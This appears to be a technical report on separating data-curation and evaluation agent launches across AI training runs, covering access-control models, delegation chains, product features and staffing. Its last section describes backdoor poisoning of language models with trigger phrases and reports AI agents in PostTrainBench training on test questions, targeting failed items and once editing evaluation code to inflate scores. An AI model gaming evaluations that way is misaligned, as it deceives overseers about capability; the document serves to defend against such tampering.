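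Under this rule, Ana can't evaluate T-7b, because its checkpoints descend from T-7. The same goes for T-9, and for T-8 if it uses her dataset. Calling the model T-10 doesn't get around the rule, as long as the training system, rather than Ana, records where each checkpoint came from. Ana has already curated data for T-7 when Ben asks to run her test suite, so the software has to refuse his request even though he has done nothing wrong. He needs a suite that someone else's agent wrote.

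The context names that Chadwick and colleagues use can't fully express this rule. The company could group related runs and write "ModelFamily=!, TrainingRun=*", which applies the exclusion across all runs in a family. But these contexts form a hierarchy in which each run has only one place, and a model can have several ancestors. T-8 might start from one model's checkpoint and use another model's dataset. To enforce the rule, the software would have to search a graph of datasets and checkpoints instead of comparing names.

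The rule's main drawback is that it blocks far too much when models share an ancestor. Suppose 12 engineers launched data-curation agents for a base model, and the company later fine-tunes it 40 times. The MMER rule keeps those engineers from evaluating one run, the base model's own. The lineage rule keeps them from evaluating all 41, including a fine-tune made years later for a purpose nobody had foreseen. Anyone who launched an evaluation agent for the base model also cannot curate data for any of the fine-tunes. The rule therefore splits the people who worked on the base model into two fixed groups, as SSD does, but changing jobs no longer lifts the restriction.

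Shared test suites have a similar effect. If the company runs one standard suite on every model, whoever launched the agent that wrote that suite can never curate data for any model. The rule also ignores proportion, so a dataset that supplied a thousandth of the training examples counts as much as one that supplied half.

The company could ignore datasets below a certain share of the total, but any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and Ana could stay under it by splitting her data into several sets unless the software added them up. It could also stop tracing the lineage at any model it has already released. The 12 engineers could then evaluate the fine-tunes once the base model is released. This is probably a reasonable compromise if other people have already tested the base model. Ana must not be able to trigger the cutoff herself, for instance by marking T-7 as released. Even then,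 if the company releases T-7 before it trains T-9, she can evaluate T-9 with most of her data still in the model.

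## Launching through another person, account or agent

The software can use the launch history to stop Ana only if her name is on the relevant entries. If the log lists her data-curation agent for T-7 under a team account, or if Ben starts the evaluation agent because she asked him to, the software compares two different names and allows the launch. A company that adopts run-scoped separation therefore has to decide whose name to record when someone launches an agent through another person, account or agent.

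### Accounts and scheduled jobs

The simplest indirect route is a second account. Many engineers have one account for everyday work and another for administration, and Ana could use one for each side of T-7. The company needs a table that links every account to one person, and the check has to compare people instead of accounts. The launch service should also refuse accounts that aren't in the table, such as a private account with a cloud provider.

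A shared service account doesn't fit in such a table, because several members of a team can start agents with it. Listing the team's manager would block the wrong person, and listing everyone with access would soon put the whole team on both sides of every run. The record should name whoever was using the account at the time.

AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* describes source identity, a feature that helps with this. An administrator can require everyone who takes on a shared role to supply a string that identifies them. The person can't change the string during the session, and it stays attached if they use the role to take on another one. Access policies can depend on the string, and a launch service could use it to look up Ana's history even when the request comes from her team's role. AWS doesn't control what people enter, so the company has to tie the string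 to the login, for example by accepting only a person's own username. AWS's log also leaves out the source identity when an AWS service acts on a person's behalf, so the company would need a separate record of those launches.

When a scheduled job launches an agent, nobody makes a request at that time. GitHub, which hosts code and runs automated jobs on it, associates each scheduled job with a user called the actor. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, someone who changes a repository's default branch becomes the actor for its scheduled jobs. If Ana wrote a job that launches evaluation agents and Ben later changed the default branch, Ben would become the actor, perhaps without having read the job. If the actor leaves the organization, the jobs keep running under that person's name as long as the account is active. This may be good enough for building software, but the launch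 rule has to identify the people who decided what the job does.

The company should attribute a scheduled launch to everyone who chose the agent, the tests or the runs that the job covers. It can ignore anyone who only changed the job's start time. The separation-of-duty check has to run every time the job launches an agent. Suppose Ana sets up a job in March that evaluates every new model, and in May she launches the data-curation agent for T-7. When the job gets to T-7 in June, the launch service has to block the evaluation, and somebody else has to launch it.

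### A colleague who starts the agent on request

If Ben starts an evaluation agent that Ana has set up, the log correctly shows that Ben started it, but Ana made the choices in its setup. GitHub has had a related problem when colleagues rerun each other's jobs. Since the change announced in GitHub's *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor* (2022), a rerun uses the privileges of the person who started the original run, and GitHub separately shows who triggered the rerun. The launch rule needs both names for a different reason, which is that Ana chose the tests and Ben decided to run the agent.

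Not every request should count as a launch. If Ana tells Ben that T-7 is ready for testing, and he chooses the agent, the tests and the settings himself, he is the only launcher. If her request counted, nobody who worked on the data could ask for an evaluation. But if he starts a configuration that she prepared, the record should name her too.

The software can detect who last edited a configuration file, but not what people said in conversation. The launch form should therefore require Ben to state who made the choices. He could lie, and separation of duty isn't meant to stop two people who deliberately collude. The requirement still helps, because Ben would have to make a false statement to do a favor he might otherwise have done without thinking.

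### Tracing a launch to its originating human

The originating human of a launch is the first person that the software reaches when it follows the chain of causes back from the request. Let sources(x) be whatever directly caused x. For an agent, that is whoever or whatever launched it. For a launch request, it is the requester and anyone whose configuration the requester used. Then:

origin(x) = { x } if x is a human

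origin(x) = ⋃_{y ∈ sources(x)} origin(y) otherwise

The chain stops at a person, so a manager who told Ana to curate data for T-7 isn't an originating human. When Ben starts a configuration that Ana prepared, both are direct sources of the request, so origin(x) contains both.

When a request arrives to start an evaluation agent for run r, the launch service makes the following check:

1. It identifies the requester and the other sources of the request.
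2. It follows every path back to a person. If a path ends at an account or a job with no person behind it, the service refuses.
3. It confirms that at least one of the people it found holds the "evaluation launcher" role.
4. It collects all of these people's launch records for r, whichever accounts they used.
5. It refuses if any of those records is for a data-curation agent. Otherwise it writes a launch record for each person and starts the agent.

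In symbols, the service may grant a request q only if origin(q) isn't empty and

∀ h ∈ origin(q) : ¬curated(h, r)

For a data-curation agent, the check is the same with the two roles swapped.

Suppose Ana launches cur-1 for T-7 on May 4. On May 20, cur-1 can't tell which of two datasets is better, so it requests a sub-agent, eval-2, to test an early checkpoint of T-7. The requester isn't a person, so the service looks up the launch record for cur-1 and finds Ana. She holds both launch roles, so the request passes step 3. Step 4 finds one record:

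(Ana, cur-1, data curator, T-7, May 4)

Evaluation conflicts with curation, so the service refuses the request. If it had checked only cur-1's previous launches, it would have found no conflict and allowed the request.

If cur-1 requests an evaluation agent for T-8 instead, and T-8 doesn't use Ana's data, the service grants the request and records Ana as the launcher. She then can't launch a data-curation agent for T-8, although she may not know about the request. To avoid this, the company could require Ana to confirm any agent request that would commit her to either curation or evaluation for a new run.

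After the refusal, cur-1 still needs its test. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that in a long chain, an agent should either take on full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. Asking Ana wouldn't help here, because she is the reason for the refusal. The request has to go to someone with no curation record for T-7, such as Ben. If he launches one evaluation agent that scores every new dataset, cur-1 can continue to work in rounds without another launch. (Whether Ana could influence that agent is a separate problem.)

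The service must also be able to trust each link in the chain. A token can carry Ana's name from one agent to the next, but a sub-agent must not be able to name one of Ben's agents as its parent. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three ways to record who delegated to whom. Two need only the signature of the organization that runs the receiving agent. The third also needs the delegating organization's signature, so stealing the receiver's key isn't enough to forge a link. A company with one launch service can avoid the problem by having the service write every link itself.

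Chains that cross company boundaries are harder to handle. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists seven requirements, starting with a chain of responsibility that others can trace, and finds no deployment in the literature that meets all seven across several organizations. If a contractor's agents evaluate T-7, the company should probably have a named employee make each launch request.

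### Chains that lead to two people

Suppose Ana and Ben share a planning agent, plan-1, which requests other agents for T-7 but does no curation or testing itself. Both have given it tasks. Ana has already launched cur-1 for T-7, and Ben has no record for that run. Now plan-1 requests an evaluation agent.

Shared agents of this kind do occur. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) reports runs of 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems. In 13 of them, an agent had more than one parent. Two parents need not lead back to two people, and the sample is too small to show how common this is. When someone withdraws a delegation, an agent keeps its authority under *VERA*'s rule as long as at least one valid path connects it to a trusted starting point. If Ana withdraws her delegation, plan-1 can go on working for Ben.

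One valid path is enough to authorize an agent, but the launch rule has to check every path and refuse the launch if any of them leads to a person with a conflicting record. If the software checked only one path, it could follow the one to Ben, find no conflict and never check Ana, which would defeat the exclusion.

Zhu and Wang keep more detail. For each running agent, they record every minimal set of authorizations that would justify it, and select one of these sets as its current basis. If Ben's authorization is enough, the selected set may leave out Ana's. The company therefore can't use such a record as its launch history, which must include everyone behind the launch and keep Ana even after she withdraws her delegation.

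Under the strict rule, if ten people share plan-1, some of them will have curated data for T-7 and others will have tested it, so plan-1 can launch neither kind of agent for that run. The company could instead trace each request to the task that caused it, and so to Ben alone if the task was his. But if plan-1 keeps notes from both people's tasks in the same memory, nobody can reliably tell whose instructions led to a request. Giving each person a separate copy of the planning agent is simpler.

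Joint approval doesn't remove the conflict. Ibrahim and Li describe a type of delegation that is valid only if several people authorize it, such as any two out of five. The company could require Ben's approval before Ana launches an evaluation agent, which would be a useful safeguard for other runs. For T-7, Ana would still be an originating human, so the service should still refuse. If a second person's approval could override the conflict, she could evaluate T-7 whenever she found someone willing to approve it.

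### Limits on the chain and limits on the person

A company could also restrict the chain of agents instead of the person who starts it. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a chain ⟨p₀, p₁, …, pₙ⟩ in which p₀ is the human and each later member gets its authority from the one before. Each member has a scope S, which lists the resources, actions and kinds of data it may use, as well as prohibited combinations of actions. At every step, software outside the model computes the new scope:

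S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

The symbol ⊓ means the new scope keeps only the permissions found in both scopes and combines their prohibitions. Six budgets, including one for the length of the chain and one for computing cost, can only shrink along the chain. A sub-agent can therefore never have more authority than the agent that created it. If the scope of cur-1 doesn't include launching evaluation agents, the service can refuse its request for eval-2 without checking any history.

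These limits don't stop Ana from launching eval-1 herself in another session, because the new chain is short and within every budget. Muruaga tested this kind of splitting, with one action in each session. It was the only one of the 24 attack variants in Muruaga's own test suite that the system let through, and Muruaga acknowledges this limitation. By contrast, a limit on the person lets Ana start a chain of eight agents, as long as all her launches for T-7 are on the same side.

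Prohibited pairs are also a poor substitute for the launch rule within one session. They apply to types of action, so a ban on combining curation launches with evaluation launches would stop Ana even in case D, where the agents work on different runs. Whoever starts the session also declares its task in advance, and the ban no longer applies if that task explicitly authorizes both actions. Muruaga designed the system mainly against agents that an attacker has manipulated, so it makes sense there to trust the human's declaration. But the launch rule is meant to restrict Ana, who would be making that declaration.

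The two kinds of limit work well together. When Ana opens a session, the service can look up her history and remove "launch evaluation for T-7" from her scope, S(p₀). No agent further down the chain can then regain that permission. The service still has to repeat the check at each launch, because Ana may open a session before she has curated anything and keep it open for weeks.

### Giving an agent a role is an administrative act

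A sub-agent with its own identity needs a role before it can work. Giving it one means adding a pair such as (eval-2, evaluator) to the user assignment, which is an administrator's job. If cur-1 can create eval-2 and make it an evaluator, then cur-1 has administrative power over that role, and so does Ana, through cur-1.

Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, in *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles*, use RBAC to control administrators as well. They separate administrative roles from ordinary ones and define a user as a human being or an autonomous agent, so the model covers roles for eval-2 as well as for Ana. The relation that controls assignment is:

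can_assign ⊆ AR × CR × 2^R

AR is the set of administrative roles, CR is the set of prerequisite conditions, and 2^R contains every possible set of ordinary roles. An entry (a, c, {x, y}) means someone with administrative role a may give role x or y to any user who meets condition c, which specifies the roles the user must already have or must not have.

In one of their examples, a project's security officer may make a member of the engineering department a production engineer if that person isn't a quality engineer, and the reverse. The company could write similar entries for its launch roles:

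| Administrative role | Prerequisite condition | Role to assign |
|---|---|---|
| Launch administrator | engineer ∧ ¬evaluation launcher | Curation launcher |
| Launch administrator | engineer ∧ ¬curation launcher | Evaluation launcher |

This is weaker than an SSD constraint. It binds only the launch administrator, and a more senior officer with different entries could give Ana both roles. Sandhu and colleagues point out that the conditions also apply only at the moment of assignment. If a senior officer later also gives a production engineer the quality engineer role, the earlier assignment stands. Under ARBAC97, the system is meant to enforce any separate constraints, such as SSD, in addition to these conditions.

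Prerequisite conditions do not enforce the launch rule for agents, because they check only the user who receives the role, here eval-2, and not Ana. Since eval-2 is a new agent with no roles, it meets any condition that only rules roles out. The company can solve this by letting only the launch service assign roles to agents, and only after the originating-human check. Neither Ana nor cur-1 then needs an administrative role.

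### Local administrators and exclusive roles

Sandhu and colleagues see exclusive roles as a way to make delegated administration safe. Once a chief security officer declares two roles exclusive, local administrators can assign roles without endangering the policy. Schaad and Moffett used Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, to examine how well this works. Alloy's analyzer searches for examples that violate a stated property.

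They described an RBAC system, ARBAC97-style administration and several separation-of-duty rules. Then they switched the rules off and asked whether an ordinary assignment could leave one person with two exclusive roles. The analyzer found such a case. A user already held one of the roles, and an administrator with authority over the other role assigned it as well. When Schaad and Moffett switched the static rule back on, the analyzer found no violation. (Alloy searches only systems up to a chosen size, so this isn't a proof.)

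The analyzer also found a gap familiar from SSD, in which an administrator adds a permission to a role and anyone holding that role can then do a whole task without breaking any exclusion.

Schaad and Moffett's motivating example is an employee who falls ill, which forces a local administrator to give the employee's roles to a colleague for a day. Similarly, a helpful administrator might make Ana an evaluation launcher while Ben is on leave. SSD blocks that assignment. Run-scoped separation allows it without harm, because the launch service still won't let her launch the evaluation for T-7.

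Schaad and Moffett's base model also doesn't prevent administrators from assigning roles to themselves. They left this open deliberately to avoid building one organization's policy into the model. The assignment operation requires someone other than the recipient to hold the administrative role, but that person doesn't have to make the assignment. If there are two administrators, either could promote themselves, so the company needs an explicit rule against self-assignment.

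### Who may change the rule and the records

If Ana can edit the exclusion rule, she can switch it off, launch eval-1 and switch it on again. If she can assign roles, she can give an agent the evaluator role without going through the launch service. If she can edit the launch records, she can delete her entry for May 4, and the service will then treat her as someone who has never worked on T-7's data.

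Access to the records matters more under run-scoped separation than under SSD, because changing the records changes what Ana may do. This is also true of the table that links accounts to people and the list of who configured each scheduled job.

*AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, a NIST security control reproduced by CSF Tools, limits the management of audit logging to a defined subset of an organization's privileged users, because privileged users who are subject to an audit may obstruct it or modify its records. Launchers are subject to the launch rule, so they should not belong to that subset.

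Static separation suits this purpose, because the conflict between administering the rule and launching agents doesn't depend on the training run. The company can create a "launch administrator" role that controls the rule, the assignments and the records, and declare two SSD constraints:

- ({launch administrator, curation launcher}, 2)
- ({launch administrator, evaluation launcher}, 2)

A single constraint on all three roles wouldn't work. With n = 2, it would also stop Ana from holding both launch roles, which run-scoped separation allows. With n = 3, an administrator could still hold one of the launch roles.

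Ana must not get these powers through an agent either. If cur-1 runs under a service account that can write to the launch log, Ana could have cur-1 remove her entry, or cur-1 might damage the log by mistake.

Someone also controls the launch administrators' roles. In ARBAC97, this is the chief security officer, and Sandhu and colleagues consider further levels of administration unnecessary. That officer could single-handedly undo the separation of duty, so the company should require a second person to approve any change to the exclusion rule.

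Each log entry in Muruaga's system contains a hash of the entry before it, so anyone who checks the chain can tell if someone has changed or removed an entry in the middle. The chain doesn't reveal whether someone has removed the most recent entries, because nothing follows them. The company should therefore regularly copy the latest hash to a place that the log's administrators can't change. Muruaga's system also refuses every action while the log is unreachable. The launch service should do the same. Otherwise, Ana could launch a data-curation agent during an outage and later evaluate the model.

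## Enforcing the rule and staffing it

GitHub already applies a similar rule to people who have an agent write code for them. Its agent, Copilot, works on a task and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project's shared code. Many projects require at least one approval before anyone can merge. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when someone asks Copilot for a pull request, their own approval doesn't count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it.

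### The requester's approval doesn't count

GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, and it applies the same restriction to the person who gave Copilot the task. Otherwise, if Ana asked Copilot to fix a bug in the training code, she could approve the pull request without a colleague's review, because Copilot would be its author. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* gives the purpose as "an independent review before merge".

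The rule works like run-scoped separation, but it applies to a pull request instead of a training run. It doesn't depend on Ana's roles, and she may approve a pull request that Ben asked for. It is also easier to apply than a rule about training runs, because Copilot opens exactly one pull request per task, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. Nobody has to work out which pull request a task belongs to.

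GitHub lets Ana give her approval but doesn't count it. A company could treat evaluations the same way, by letting Ana launch evaluation agents for T-7 but requiring someone else's evaluation before release. She could then test her data repeatedly without waiting for Ben. But she could also fit her data to the test questions, so the evaluation required for release would need questions she hasn't seen.

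The rule has no effect in a project that requires no approvals. Another gap is that anyone with write access can ask Copilot for changes to an open pull request by commenting on it. GitHub's documentation excludes the person who asked for the pull request, but doesn't mention people who direct the agent afterward, so Ben might be able to have Copilot rewrite half of Ana's pull request and then approve it himself. A company that restricts launchers also has to decide whether to restrict people who give new instructions to a running agent.

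### When Copilot's own approval counts

Copilot can also review code, but until September 2026 its reviews were only comments. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced an option that lets Copilot submit an approval that counts. The option is off by default and still in public preview. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organization or a single repository (where GitHub stores a project's code), and can choose which files Copilot may approve. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's.

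Neither the announcement nor GitHub's overview of code review makes an exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote. The overview says that an approval from Copilot satisfies the requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would". Copilot also reviews its own pull requests. In August, GitHub (2026) extended full reviews to those opened by its cloud agent, the version of Copilot that works on tasks by itself. The option therefore appears to cover Copilot's own work, but GitHub doesn't explicitly confirm this, so a company should try it in a test repository first.

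If Copilot's approval counts and the project requires only one, Ana can ask for a change, Copilot can write and approve it, and Ana can merge it. Her own approval still doesn't count, so nobody has broken GitHub's rule, but she is the only person involved. A company that lets Copilot's approvals count can still involve a second person by requiring two approvals, assuming Copilot can supply only one of them. It could also limit Copilot's approvals to files where a mistake would do little harm, such as help pages.

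Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes. GitHub presents this as a way to test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets Ana's pull request change the instructions Copilot uses to review it. The company should therefore keep instruction files off the list of files Copilot may approve. GitHub recommends having specific teams approve changes to Copilot's configuration files.

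A reviewing agent does not count as a second person, even if it catches every problem. GitHub's *Application card* warns that Copilot may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and recommends careful human review as well.

### Where the launch check belongs

A training system has at least three places where software could check a launch.

Each request to the agent platform, where engineers start agents, identifies the engineer and the kind of agent they want, so the platform can reject Ana's request before anything starts. But the platform controls only the agents that people start on it, and Ana could run a coding agent on her laptop instead.

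The job scheduler, which assigns processors to jobs, can detect which checkpoint a job loads. But it may have no information about the job's purpose, and an agent that edits a dataset through ordinary file access may never submit a job.

The credential issuer gives agents the tokens they need to open the training data or the checkpoints. If the data stores accept only these tokens, no agent can work on T-7 without one, wherever it was launched. The issuer can treat a request to change training data as curation and a request to record scores as evaluation.

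AWS has two services that could do this. AgentCore Identity verifies a user's token before it issues the agent a token that identifies both the user and the agent. Amazon Cognito can run a company's own code before it issues a token, and that code could look up Ana's launches for T-7 and refuse the token.

The credential issuer is probably the best place for the binding check, because it is the hardest to bypass. The agent platform can run the same check earlier, so Ana gets a clear refusal instead of an agent that can't open its files. Agents may work for days, and their tokens expire sooner, so the issuer should distinguish token renewals from new launches.

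### What PERMIS needed to remember

Chadwick and colleagues built their multi-session rule, MMER, into PERMIS, an existing authorization system. In PERMIS, an enforcement point inside the application requests a decision from a separate decision point. If Ana launched an agent, the enforcement point would send the details that MMER stores in the history, the launch's settings, and circumstances such as the time of day.

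Enforcing a rule about past actions requires knowing who the person is, while ordinary RBAC can work from the role alone, so Chadwick and colleagues made the user ID mandatory. They could pass the business context (here the training run) along with the circumstances that PERMIS already accepted, so they didn't have to change its programming interface.

PERMIS logs every request and its answer in a cryptographically protected audit trail. It also keeps the relevant history in memory so it can check new requests quickly. After a restart, it rebuilds that memory from the last *n* audit trails, starting at time *t*. An administrator sets *n* and *t*.

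These settings could defeat a launch rule. Suppose PERMIS restarts on June 10 with *t* set to June 1. Ana's data-curation launch for T-7 on May 4 is still in the audit trail but no longer in memory. If nobody has launched anything for T-7 since June 1, the procedure treats T-7 as a new run and lets her evaluate it. The launch service should create an empty history when the company registers a run. It could then treat a missing history as an error and refuse the launch.

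Chadwick and colleagues note that PERMIS relies on a person having the same ID in every session, but some login systems issue a new one each time, and two organizations may use different IDs for the same person. If Ana also had an account with a contractor, PERMIS would need a link between her two identities. They also expected the implementation to scale poorly, because rebuilding the history takes time, and planned to move it to a relational database. Poor scaling would matter less for launches, since even 1,000 a day would produce only 365,000 records a year, which is little for a modern database.

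Refusing every launch while the history is unavailable is safe, but it stops new work on every run. Agents that are already running can continue. To reduce the disruption, the company could still let people launch if they have only ever held one of the two launch roles, since they can't have used the other. This would require a separate copy of past role assignments, and the service would have to save these launches and add them to the history afterward. Someone who holds only one role today wouldn't automatically qualify, because they may have changed jobs, as Ana does in case E.

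### What current products can express

Microsoft Entra supports something close to static separation. Administrators put access rights into packages that people can request, and can mark one package as incompatible with another. A person who has the first package can't request the second, and an administrator can't assign it to them either, according to Microsoft's *Configure separation of duties checks for an access package in entitlement management*.

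The setting works in only one direction. If the evaluation package lists the curation package as incompatible, Ana, who has curation, can't request evaluation. But Ben, who has evaluation, can still request curation unless an administrator also configures the reverse. People who already have both packages keep them, but they can't request the evaluation package again. Unlike the RBAC standard, Entra accepts a rule that existing assignments violate. It lists the people affected and leaves the company to resolve the conflicts.

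Entra also doesn't check what people have done in the past. Microsoft's introduction to the feature explains that a blocked user can give up their existing access and then request the other package. Users can therefore carry out case E themselves, subject to any approval the new package requires.

Agents can also receive access packages, which Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* recommends partly because of the separation-of-duties checks. According to Microsoft's guide to agent access, either an agent or its sponsor can request a package. But the separation-of-duties checks compare each agent's packages and do not account for who launched it, as in the agent-as-user model.

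The sponsor field doesn't solve this. Microsoft requires a sponsor for every new agent identity, but a person who creates one through an application becomes its sponsor only if the request names nobody else, so Ana could create both agents and name Ben as the sponsor of one.

Kubernetes, which many companies use to run jobs on clusters of machines, can't express an exclusion in its access roles. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, permissions only add up, and there are no "deny" rules. A role can be limited to one namespace, a named section of the cluster, so a company could give each training run its own namespace and create separate launch roles for T-7 and T-8, but it couldn't declare those roles mutually exclusive. However, Kubernetes can call an outside service before it accepts a new job, and that service could make the launch check.

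AWS has deny rules, and the organization-wide policy it recommends for keeping agents out of human roles relies on tags. A company could adapt this policy by tagging everyone who has launched a data-curation agent for T-7 and denying them the role for evaluating it. Because the policy would check the tags and not the launch history, the company would need its own software to add a tag after each launch and prevent anyone else from removing it.

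### How many engineers the rule needs

The rule works only if someone else can launch the agent when the software refuses Ana. Qihua Wang and Ninghui Li studied this kind of question in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Authorization Systems* (2010). A workflow is satisfiable if the organization can assign an authorized person to every step without breaking a constraint. It is resilient if the remaining people can still complete it when up to a given number are absent.

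Finding a valid assignment is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every large workflow. But Wang and Li also give an algorithm for constraints that only require two steps to be done by the same person or by different people. Its running time grows quickly with the number of steps but only moderately with the number of people. For one curation launch and one evaluation launch, a team of 20 has 380 ways to assign two different people, which a computer can check immediately.

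Resiliency to absences can be static, decremental or dynamic. In static resiliency, the absences occur before the work starts and don't change. In decremental resiliency, people may leave during the work but don't return. In dynamic resiliency, different people may be absent at each step, and anyone may return.

The kind of absence makes a large difference to run-scoped separation. Suppose one training run may need several launches of each kind, and at most *t* people are absent at once. (In the decremental case, at most *t* people leave altogether.) Under SSD, everyone has one launch role. Under run-scoped separation, everyone has both and can do both jobs. The smallest teams that can always continue are:

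| Absent people | SSD | Run-scoped, absent people don't return during the run | Run-scoped, absent people may return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| *t* | 2*t* + 2 | *t* + 2 | 2*t* + 2 |

Static separation of duty needs *t* + 1 people on each side, because all *t* absent people might be on the same side. Under run-scoped separation, people who haven't yet launched anything for the run can take either side. If *t* people leave for good, two remaining people are enough, as long as the company commits a new person to a side only when it has to.

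People who return from leave can complicate staffing because their earlier work still counts under the rule. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are the whole team. Ana launches a data curation agent for T-7 and goes on vacation, and Carla launches the next one. Then Ana returns and Ben falls ill. Ana and Carla are both at work, but neither can evaluate T-7 because both have launched curation agents for it. The company has to wait for Ben or hire a fourth engineer.

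For a single run, then, run-scoped separation reduces the number of engineers needed only if the company can tolerate an occasional delay. The reduction is larger when runs overlap. Suppose three new runs need data curation in May while an older run needs evaluation. In June, the three new runs need evaluation and a fourth new run needs curation. Each job takes one engineer the whole month.

Under SSD, the company needs three curation launchers for May and three evaluation launchers for June, so it employs six people, two of whom have no launch work in any given month. Under run-scoped separation, four people can cover both months by evaluating each other's runs. To cover one absence a month, SSD needs eight people and run-scoped separation needs five.

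These are the minimum numbers if every engineer is good at both jobs, which may be expensive or unrealistic. Under the lineage rule, the company would also need more people if the runs shared data.

A team as small as Ana and Ben's could borrow a colleague from another team to launch evaluations, provided the colleague knows enough to choose the tests. This would cost much less than hiring someone.

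### Emergency overrides

Sometimes waiting is worse than breaking the rule. Suppose a customer reports that T-7, which is already in service, gives dangerous medical advice. Ben is on a flight, and only Ana can launch an evaluation of a corrected checkpoint today.

When someone needs access from two incompatible packages as an exception, Microsoft advises the administrator to create a separate package that combines them, so approvers and auditors can see who has this access and why. The combined package can require an extra approval, expire sooner and be reviewed more often.

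For the launch rule, the company could grant Ana permission for one evaluation of one checkpoint, with an expiry time. Someone with no part in T-7's data should approve the permission. The launch service should leave her earlier records in place and mark the new record as an override.

An evaluation has an advantage over a payment here because someone else can repeat it. The checkpoint will still exist when Ben lands, so he can launch his own evaluation, choose the tests and compare the results. Until then, the company should use Ana's result only for decisions it can reverse. It might put the corrected model into service for a day, but it shouldn't publish the weights, because it can't get them back.

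Exceptions can also stay in force after the reason for them is gone. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) let administrators exempt Copilot from selected rules, partly because the agent couldn't sign its commits. According to GitHub's current guidance, it now can. An exemption granted for that reason is no longer needed, but it may still be in force if nobody set an end date.

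A later review can use GitHub's audit log as evidence. The log can identify the user, the agent's session and whether an agent performed the action. That covers much of a launch record, but not the training run or the agent's role. The log also doesn't contain the agent's step-by-step transcript. According to GitHub's guidance on governing agents, administrators can see sessions from the last 28 days and can't export the transcripts, so a quarterly review would come too late to see the sessions behind many overrides. Reviewers should also count the overrides. If half of all evaluations need one, the team is too small and overrides are no longer limited to emergencies.

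### Published standards and practice

Control AC-5 in NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security controls, covers separation of duties. It requires an organization to identify and document the duties that need separation and to set up access permissions that support that separation. The organization chooses the duties, so a company could list data-curation launches and evaluation launches, but AC-5 doesn't require it to.

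One example in AC-5's guidance is that people who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. The "launch administrator" role proposed earlier combines the two, so a company that follows this advice should put the launch records under a separate role. The guidance also says that violations can span several systems, and Ana's launches could easily involve more than one if curation and evaluation run on different platforms.

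NIST's work on agent identity would help a company enforce a launch rule, but it doesn't determine which people may launch which agents.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published related controls. The stricter security measures Anthropic introduced for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 include two-party authorization for access to model weights. This protects the weights from theft but doesn't require different people to choose the training data and run the evaluation. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and advises the company's leadership. This involves more people in the decision to release a model, but one engineer could still have launched the agents that chose the training data and produced the evaluation scores.

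No frontier developer appears to have published a rule that bars one person from launching both kinds of agent for the same training run.

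## Does the bar prevent what it is meant to prevent?

A launch service could refuse Ana every time it should and still leave T-7 no better tested. Whether the refusals do any good depends on five premises:

1. Someone who controls both the training data and the tests can hide tampering more easily than someone who controls only one of them.
2. People inside AI companies do tamper with the development of models.
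3. Launching an agent gives a person control that they couldn't get in another way.
4. Needing an accomplice puts people off.
5. Agents launched by different people check each other independently.

A company that worries only about honest mistakes can skip the premises about insiders and accomplices, because those concern deliberate abuse. The other three premises matter for both mistakes and abuse.

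### Tampering with the data alone

A dishonest curator may not need the tests. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write normally until the trigger phrase appeared and then produce nonsense.

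The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. It didn't work with 100 documents.

The same team also poisoned fine-tuning data, which is closer to what cur-1 would select. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model without the backdoor.

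This is a problem for the launch rule. If Ana plants a backdoor, Ben can launch an honest evaluation and find nothing, because he doesn't know the trigger. The backdoor may wear off, but that wouldn't depend on who launched the evaluation. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor, and they didn't test whether any of their backdoors would survive the full training that companies give a model before release.

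Let *d* be what the rule adds for a given problem with T-7, measured as the chance that Ben's evaluation reveals the problem minus the chance that Ana's own evaluation would have revealed it. For a backdoor with a secret trigger, *d* is close to zero.

### Tampering that an honest test can reveal

A good test does detect other kinds of tampering. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one processor to raise a small base model's score on a benchmark. The agents found their own data and wrote their own training code. They could run the evaluation script but were not allowed to change it or train on the test questions. A separate language model then audited their code and data, and any run it flagged got the untrained model's score.

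In an extended round of runs, the audit produced 23 contamination flags, spread over five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best average score, had 12 of them in 84 runs. The methods varied a lot:

- One agent loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times in the training data.
- Claude Opus 4.6 once copied programming problems from the test and renamed the functions, which hid where they came from.
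- It also looked up which test items the model was getting wrong and wrote training examples for exactly those failures.
- In an early trial with simpler instructions, an agent edited the evaluation code to inflate the scores.

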